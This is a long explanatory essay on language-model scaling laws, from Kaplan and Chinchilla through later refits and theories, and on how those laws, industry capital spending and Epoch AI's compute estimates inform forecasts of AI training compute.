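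Researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu found the pattern before OpenAI did. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models on larger and larger portions of the same dataset and recorded how fast the errors declined. The work took about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips. It covered translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and in all four the error followed a power law:

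error ≈ constant × (amount of data)^(−exponent)

A power law is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and the exponent is the line's steepness. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. Most earlier theory had predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but the measured values usually lay between 0.07 and 0.35. For translation the exponent was 0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8.5%, compared with 29% for an exponent of 0.5.

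The straight line holds only for intermediate amounts of data. Models trained on very little data do hardly better than guessing, and with enough data the error should level off at a minimum that no model can beat. Hestness and colleagues also found that better model designs lowered the line without making it steeper. This suggested that the steepness depended on the problem, and that nobody could yet calculate it in advance.

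### Kaplan's three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues extended the method to model size and compute. They trained transformers ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell as a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as the other inputs did not limit performance.

| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
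|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The compute figure comes from 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 would reach about 2.67 with ten times the compute. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate continues, a millionfold increase would take between eight and nine years.

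These returns diminished steeply but very regularly. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude and the parameter trend over six, although the data trend covered only a little more than two. The model's shape hardly mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the total parameter count fixed, the loss changed by only a few percent. For anyone who wanted to treat training compute as an indicator of progress, this was the first good evidence that the total amount mattered more than most details of how developers used it.

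The exponents also implied how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and data. The best model size grew as compute^0.73 and the data as compute^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI broadly followed this approach with GPT-3, and other laboratories then trained even larger models on about the same amount of text.

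### Chinchilla

Two years later, researchers at DeepMind concluded that these models were far too big for their compute budgets. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the model size at each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones used up the compute before they had processed enough text. This best size grew as compute^0.49. Two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46.

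An exponent of about 0.5 means that model size and training data should each grow by a factor of 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. In practice this came to about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 1.7, and DeepMind's own Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, had about one.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with about as much compute as Gopher but more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It scored higher than Gopher in 51 subjects and lower in four. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

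The test was imperfect because Chinchilla's developers had also changed the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes in the parameters), the numerical precision and the mix of training text. Their own trial on a 680-million-parameter model showed that the new optimizer and precision lowered the loss by themselves. But a smaller comparison supported the same conclusion. With 10^21 FLOP each, a model with 2.80 billion parameters, close to the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, beat one with 4.74 billion, close to Kaplan's recommendation.

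Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because many words can reasonably follow a sentence. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

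The new recipe removes most of a contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had noticed in their own formulas. Under their recipe, data grew so slowly that loss could eventually fall only as compute^−0.03, while their compute law predicted compute^−0.05. The two predictions crossed at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude, and the laws had to fail at or before that point. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute a few months later, and Grok 4 used nearly 600 times the compute at the crossing point. If data instead grows as compute^0.5, as in the new recipe, Kaplan's data exponent gives compute^−0.048. This is almost the same slope as the compute law, so the predictions no longer cross anywhere near that point.

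### Why the two recipes disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run. When they measured the loss partway through, the rate had hardly begun to fall, so the loss was higher than it needed to be.

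This turned out to be a minor factor. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed over 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size fell as follows:

| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
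| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also match the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no fall in the learning rate | 0.50 |

The starting value is well above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw figure was 0.88, which they adjusted to 0.73 to account for batch size (the amount of text processed in each step). The last layer of the model, which turns its internal state into a probability for each token, accounts for little of a large model's compute but most of a very small one's. The warm-up took 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size, so the smallest models were still warming up when their training should have ended. These errors distorted the results most for small models, which tilted the fitted line.

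Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced the disagreement mainly to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. When Pearce and Song removed those parameters from Chinchilla's formula and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan had used, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

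Both explanations involve parts of a model that matter only at small scale, although Porian and colleagues attribute well under half of the gap to those parts. Developers built models of the wrong size for two years because they followed a power law that fitted closely over many orders of magnitude. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate that the corrected recipe cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four for the largest models.

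*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that other researchers have reproduced Chinchilla's ratio and that it is robust to sizeable perturbations. But the ratio minimises loss for a fixed amount of training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model needs less compute to run, so developers often train one on far more text than the ratio recommends. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

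### What the refit corrected

The formula contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that its fitted values implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. They recovered the data for 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, left out five outliers and refitted the formula.

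The original fitting program stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the Chinchilla paper's lead researchers confirmed. The same fault made the error bars far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. They also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

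The refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter. The two versions predict similar losses for Gopher and Chinchilla but divide them up differently:

| Model | Fit | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Original, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | Original, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |
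| Gopher | Refit | 1.82 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | Refit | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

The refit raises the floor, so more parameters and data could lower Gopher's loss by at most 0.18, rather than the 0.27 implied by the original values.

The floor also changes how much ten times the compute reduces the loss. Kaplan's compute law has no floor, so it gives an 11% fall at any scale. With the corrected formula, Pearce and Song calculate that the loss above the floor shrinks as compute^−0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. Chinchilla's predicted loss would fall from 1.97 to 1.92, or by less than 3%. The percentage fall in total loss is a poor summary of progress, because a small fall close to the floor may go with a large gain in ability.

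Nobody knows exactly where the floor is. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs on computer code. Chinchilla's formula had an average error of 1.03% and gave a floor of about 0.22, while a more flexible formula had an average error of 0.82% and gave a floor of zero. The other constants are no more certain. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the fitted value of A for the same collection of Wikipedia text was either 4.26 million or 239, depending on which training runs were included.

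Scaling laws' predictions of loss are much more reliable than their fitted constants. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas to the recovered Chinchilla runs for models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used them to predict the loss of the larger models. A power law was off by 1.34% on average and a curved formula by 0.79%. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen slight curvature in their own results and set it aside. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's formulas. On one full collection of training runs, its formula cut the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds, but it was barely better than Chinchilla's in the most distant extrapolations. Errors of a percent or two are small relative to the total loss, but for a model like Chinchilla they are a sizeable fraction of the 0.16 by which its loss exceeds the floor.

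### How better methods and data move the curve

A scaling law describes one way of training on one kind of text. When researchers find a better design or a cleaner dataset, the same compute achieves a lower loss. Ho and colleagues measured how fast this happens across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that had published results on standard collections of text. They added a term for the publication date to Chinchilla's formula and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a wide uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

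This leads to the idea of effective compute, the amount of compute that would have been needed to reach the same loss with the methods of some earlier year:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since the reference year

A halving time of 8.4 months is a 2.7-fold gain each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, it would make effective compute grow about 13-fold a year, or between 9-fold and 32-fold across Ho and colleagues' range. A chart of training compute alone therefore understates, by an uncertain amount, the growth in what developers can achieve with it.

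The trend, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, in addition to a roughly million-fold increase in training compute. Ho and colleagues were wary of the 22,000-fold figure because no pair of models in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. They also warned that some improvements might work only at large scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small transformer, swapped individual components for older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. One set produced a 7.9-fold gain in combination, although the individual gains multiplied to 21.7. Even with estimates from other research, they could account for less than a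 100-fold gain at small scale.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. Its advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Hestness and colleagues had found that better designs shift the line without changing its slope. The move to transformers is an exception, although the changes made to transformers since 2017 fit the rule. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, and the move to transformers and the switch to Chinchilla's recipe made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The largest models in the study had only 29 million parameters, so the reconstruction relies on a long extrapolation. If it is right, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on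 the growth of compute, so the two can't be added together as independent trends.

Ho and colleagues could not separate the effects of better methods and better data. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Jerry Han did so for small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

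The two gains were largely independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or a doubling every 13 months, which is near the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range. But 10^19 FLOP is only about one thirty-thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, and both figures could be quite different at the scale of the best models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They also think better designs have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a test on small models would miss.

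### Regularities without an agreed derivation

The link between carbon dioxide and trapped heat has a much firmer basis. Physicists can measure in a laboratory which wavelengths of infrared light the gas absorbs, then calculate how much more heat the atmosphere will hold at a higher concentration, without fitting a curve to past temperatures. The eventual warming is less certain because clouds and water vapour also respond. But unlike the constants in a scaling law, which change with the text, the tokens and the training method, the gas's absorption does not change with time.

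Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. Physicists later derived that law from the motion of the molecules. Kaplan and colleagues had no such derivation and called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious". They wrote that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust their scaling laws.

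Researchers have since proposed several explanations, many of which start from patterns in language. In ordinary text, a few words are very common and many are rare, and their frequencies follow a power law known as Zipf's law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law from this pattern but does not predict the exponents that researchers observe. A power law in the data may not be necessary. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power-law scaling in models trained on random walks through a network of points, which had no explicit power law.

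The most specific prediction so far comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their argument begins with how far back in a text a model can usefully look. Words that are far apart are only weakly related, and a small dataset is too noisy to reveal weak relationships. With more data, the model can learn from words further back, which makes the next one easier to predict. Two properties of the text then set the pace:

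- β measures how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows.
- γ measures how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model uses more of the preceding text.

(This β is unrelated to the one in Chinchilla's formula.) The noise in a dataset of P tokens shrinks as P^(−1/2), so the useful distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). The avoidable part of the loss shrinks as that distance to the power −γ, which gives:

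exponent for data = γ / (2β)

No term in this formula is adjusted to match the scaling curve. Cagnetta and colleagues tested it on simple children's stories and Wikipedia articles, and the predicted slopes agreed well with the slopes they measured in trained models. The test was not fully independent, because they had no practical way to calculate γ directly from the text, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models. The theory applies only when data is the limiting factor and gives no exponent for parameters or compute, so a developer planning a run ten times larger than any before still has to rely on the fitted curve.

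## Scaling laws as a plan for spending

A scaling law can tell a company roughly how well a larger model will predict text before the company pays to train it. This has made the laws useful to people who set budgets. The process has four steps:

1. Researchers train small models and fit a scaling law to their losses.
2. They use the law to predict the loss of a much larger model.
3. The prediction helps to persuade managers and investors to pay for the larger run.
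4. The finished model becomes a new point on the chart of training compute. If its loss is close to the prediction, the case for a still larger run gets stronger.

### From small runs to GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 is the first clear example of a scaling law being used to plan spending. All ten people who wrote Kaplan's scaling-law paper also worked on GPT-3, including Dario Amodei, who had co-written the 2018 post on compute. Brown and colleagues noted that each recent increase in model size had improved results, and that the loss followed a smooth trend. They thought that the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt might improve just as strongly. To test this, they followed Kaplan's recipe and trained a model with ten times as many parameters as any comparable earlier model.

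The loss stayed close to the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute. Doubling a model's size had recently added only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and other researchers had concluded that using far more hardware and data was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues answered that GPT-3 had raised the LAMBADA record from 68.0% to 76.2% without examples in the prompt, and to 86.4% with them.

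Predictions matter more as runs get more expensive, because the developer may get only one attempt. Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, but they could not afford to retrain the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a related reason for working on predictable scaling: developers can't tune a very large model extensively.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, which had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The prediction was accurate for loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, so at the same price per operation the largest of those small runs would have cost about $4,000. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems,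 using models with up to a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

This is strong evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it drove the decision to spend. OpenAI predicted the loss shortly after the run had started, so that forecast can't have been the reason for starting. OpenAI also didn't disclose GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders had to estimate its position on the compute chart. Some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, for example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

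### The case for exponential spending

A company also needs a reason to think that a lower loss is worth the money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave one in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that spending more apparently brings "continuous and predictable gains". His second observation was that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, which leads to much more use. His third was that as intelligence rises in equal steps, its social and economic value grows faster than exponentially. Altman therefore saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

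The argument depends on the third observation. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying resources by the same factor, say ten. An investor whose costs rise tenfold while the value of the result only doubles will soon stop paying. Scaling laws can't rule this out because they predict a model's loss, not its value. Altman gave no measurement of value either, and he had an obvious interest in the conclusion.

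Sales have since provided better evidence. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) that revenue from renting out computing power and related services in the third quarter of 2026 was up from a year earlier by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google. But the companies' capital expenditure, their spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, has grown so fast that most of them now spend more cash than they take in. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiled the spending figures below from company results, and the cash flows are from Yicai. All are in billions of dollars.

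| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | over 140 (estimate) | 170 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 | −2.1 |

The four companies spent 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025. Fitzgerald thinks their total is likely to reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

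These totals are a poor measure of how much spending scaling laws have caused, because they include buildings, ordinary cloud services and the chips that run finished models for customers. Executives also justify the spending by citing customer demand. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI boom*. By 2026, therefore, results encouraged further investment largely by bringing in revenue, and the fitted curves were only part of the case for it.

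Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 cost $40 million, counting energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, which is a better guide to how much a developer must raise in advance. In 2024 they expected the most expensive run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, based on growth of 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, which would bring the billion-dollar run forward to late 2025.

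Epoch AI also estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two growth rates gives 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, more than three-quarters of that growth comes from higher spending, and the rest from better performance per dollar.

### Moore's law as a target

The chip industry had already used a chart for planning. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted five points and predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years, to about 65,000. In 1975 Intel was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components, according to *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the chip-printing specialist Chris Mack. Moore then revised the doubling time to two years.

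The prediction later became a target. In an interview with Mollick (2006), Moore said he didn't think anyone was planning their business around it in 1975. By 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association was using the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped chip makers, investors and governments plan together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Moore's remark that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knows it will fall behind if it departs from the trend. Mack agrees that nothing about the law was inevitable and credits the engineers and companies that worked to keep it going.

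Mollick shows that Moore's law also looked steadier than it was. Moore left the chips of 1965 to 1968 off his 1975 graph because they were less complex than manufacturing allowed, and including them would have made the line much less regular. The doubling time and the type of chip used to measure the trend also changed. Even so, the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, while competitors were trying to match the trend.

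The finances of AI are less favourable than those of chip making. Mack explains that the machines that print circuits cost 100 times as much in 2015 as 35 years earlier, but also worked 100 times as fast. Together with better yields and larger wafers, this kept the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon about the same for decades. Chip makers could therefore offer more transistors for the same money, whereas AI developers have stayed on their trend by spending several times more each year on the largest training run.

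### What a deliberate trend is worth as evidence

When compute rises as forecast, it does so partly because people believed the forecast, so the rise confirms the forecast less strongly than it seems to. The Keeling curve doesn't have this problem, because nobody burns fuel in order to keep it rising.

The objection applies much less to loss. A company can decide how much compute to use but not what loss will result, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 were real tests of the scaling laws. The tests weren't perfectly neutral, since OpenAI had designed its training methods to scale predictably, and companies have little reason to publish predictions that fail. But spending more would not have lowered the loss if the laws had been wrong.

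A trend that companies want to continue is fairly dependable while they have money, because they can borrow, find better suppliers or redesign a data centre when they meet an obstacle. They also commit to spending years ahead. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September 2026, which makes a sudden halt to its building programme unlikely.

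But a few boards of directors could end the trend, and investors can put pressure on them. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, the worst trading day in its history, although slow growth in its search business was part of the reason. Amazon's fell by about 7%. Yicai reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six of the largest spenders to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029. If lenders become less willing to lend before then, the growth in compute could slow sharply even if the scaling laws still hold.

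### Longer waits between steps

Growth might also slow without any loss of confidence. Epoch AI argued in an essay with figures up to mid-2025 that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because the cost is enormous and the return uncertain. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait until the resulting model is on sale, and then decide whether to continue. Each step takes longer than the last because larger amounts of compute need things that take longer to build:

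| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

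Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. The size of that delay is the least convincing part of the argument. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, which would add about two years by Epoch AI's own estimate, not five. Epoch AI also acknowledged that developers can build faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical.

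Epoch AI's figures for November 2026 don't yet show the predicted slowdown, with training compute still growing fivefold a year. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the rate covers the whole period since 2020 and a recent slowdown would barely change it. The essay had also allowed for another one to two years of such growth if developers used a larger share of their chips for training.

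The evidence on construction is mixed. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, in line with the essay. The essay expected Meta's Hyperion site to exceed 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but the schedule seems to have moved earlier. Epoch AI now expects the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, about two and a half times the capacity of today's largest known data centre. However, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were behind schedule.

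The argument's step about cautious investors has held up worst. Amazon plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 even though its free cash flow was negative over the past year, and Alphabet has signed its purchase commitments without waiting to see what this year's data centres earn.

Chip supply may be a firmer limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold a year in 2023. If supply keeps growing at that rate and the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, the largest run's share of new supply doubles every year. Starting from 1%, that share would reach 100% in less than seven years.

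### When exponential growth levels off

Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* argues that every exponential trend in the real world eventually flattens. The difficulty of removing heat from tiny transistors limited Moore's law, and the size of the human population limited Metcalfe's law, which says that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. Metcalfe's law is a weaker precedent because quadratic growth is slower than exponential growth. For AI, the limit could be power and water, a financial shock, or public disappointment with what the technology delivers.

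The sceptics are right that the growth will end, but that is little help in predicting when. Moore's law lasted for decades, while the trend OpenAI reported in 2018 ended almost immediately.

The cost figures give a rough date for when the present trend might become unaffordable. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the price of the hardware behind the largest runs grew 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise from $800 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $730 billion in the second half of 2030, as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on everything in 2026. If hardware costs instead grew 3.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure for training costs, they would reach that level two years earlier. Developers could postpone the date by training for longer on the same chips, or they could let growth slow to a rate they can afford, as they did after 2018.

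## Epoch AI's compute database and the loss of disclosure

To tell whether training compute is still growing as fast as before, outsiders need to know how much each new model used. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, keeps the largest public record, which covers more than 3,500 models from 1950 to the present. Like the Mauna Loa record, it follows one quantity in one unit over many years. But Epoch AI works out most of its figures from what developers publish, because it has no instrument that measures compute. Since 2023, the developers of the most powerful models have published very little.

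### Three eras

The database began with the 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues, who estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems, about eight times as many as OpenAI's chart of 2018 covered. They divided the history into three eras:

| Era | Systems | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17–29 months |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022 (ordinary models) | 72 | 5.7 months | 4–9 months |
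| Large-scale models, from September 2015 | 16 | 9.9 months | 8–17 months |

In the first era, compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, and around 2010 growth sped up. Then, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, large companies trained some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. Sevilla and colleagues treated these models as a separate trend. They thought Amodei and Hernandez's 3.4-month doubling time came partly from fitting a single trend to a small sample that mixed the two groups.

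The third era was the least certain. Sevilla and colleagues chose its models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical test. There were also so few models that the slower growth could be noise. Epoch AI now uses a simpler category, frontier models, which are those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out.

### Which models get in

Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, had over 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, cost over $1 million to develop, or mattered historically. It runs an automated web search for new releases every week, and staff aim to add major models within two weeks. To find models above 10^25 FLOP, it also checks recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the top of benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for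 sharing AI models.

These searches find models that somebody has released or written about, so they are likely to miss failed training runs and models that companies keep for their own use. NOAA, by contrast, keeps even its rejected readings in the public file.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute

If a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure. Otherwise, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods, the same two that OpenAI used in 2018. Staff prefer to count operations from the model's design and data, which for most language models means 6 × parameters × training tokens. If they don't know those, they start from the hardware:

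training compute = chips × training time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. In large training runs it is typically 30–50%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

One worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020. OpenAI reported that the largest version took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the days each one ran. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 can perform 125 × 10^12 operations per second, and a utilisation of 30%:

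2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22, or two-thirds higher. The number format can matter more. MedBERT's developers reported using one chip for a week for their medical language model but did not report the format, which alone could change the result by a factor of four.

For some models, Epoch AI has to estimate compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the amount of compute that matches the new model's scores. This method overstates the compute of a better-designed model, which scores higher with the same compute. If efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, comparing a new model with models a year older would overstate its compute by about that factor. Epoch AI reduces the problem by comparing models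 of similar efficiency. It also advises researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute, since the result would be circular.

Each record has one of three labels, which correspond to 90% confidence intervals:

| Label | Possible error in either direction | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold | Published figures, or only utilisation assumed |
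| Likely | 10-fold | An important detail, such as number format, is missing |
| Speculative | 31-fold | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

GPT-4 is in the last group. Epoch AI's central estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, based on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. An error of up to 31-fold in either direction would put the true figure anywhere from twice GPT-3's compute to slightly more than Grok 4's. The label applies to the least certain of a model's compute, size and dataset, so the error in the compute estimate may be smaller.

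The unit has also changed a little. Epoch AI counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the shorter format is less precise and chips process it faster. Before 2019, developers typically trained in 32-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI believes most of the largest runs now use 8-bit. Some of the growth in FLOP therefore comes from the switch to shorter formats.

### The growth rates in November 2026

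Epoch AI bases its figure of fivefold annual growth since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, on the five largest language models at any time. Random errors in single estimates mostly cancel out in a trend this steep, but shared errors do not. If Epoch AI's estimates were all three times too high for the newest models but right for those from 2020, the true growth rate over six years would be about 4.2-fold a year.

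The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs that this growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

### What developers stopped publishing

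In 2020 OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 for anyone to calculate its training compute. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, training data, hardware and compute, citing competition and safety.

Other companies have done much the same, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, show. The index gives AI developers up to 100 points, one for each item of information they disclose about their main model and how they made it:

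| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

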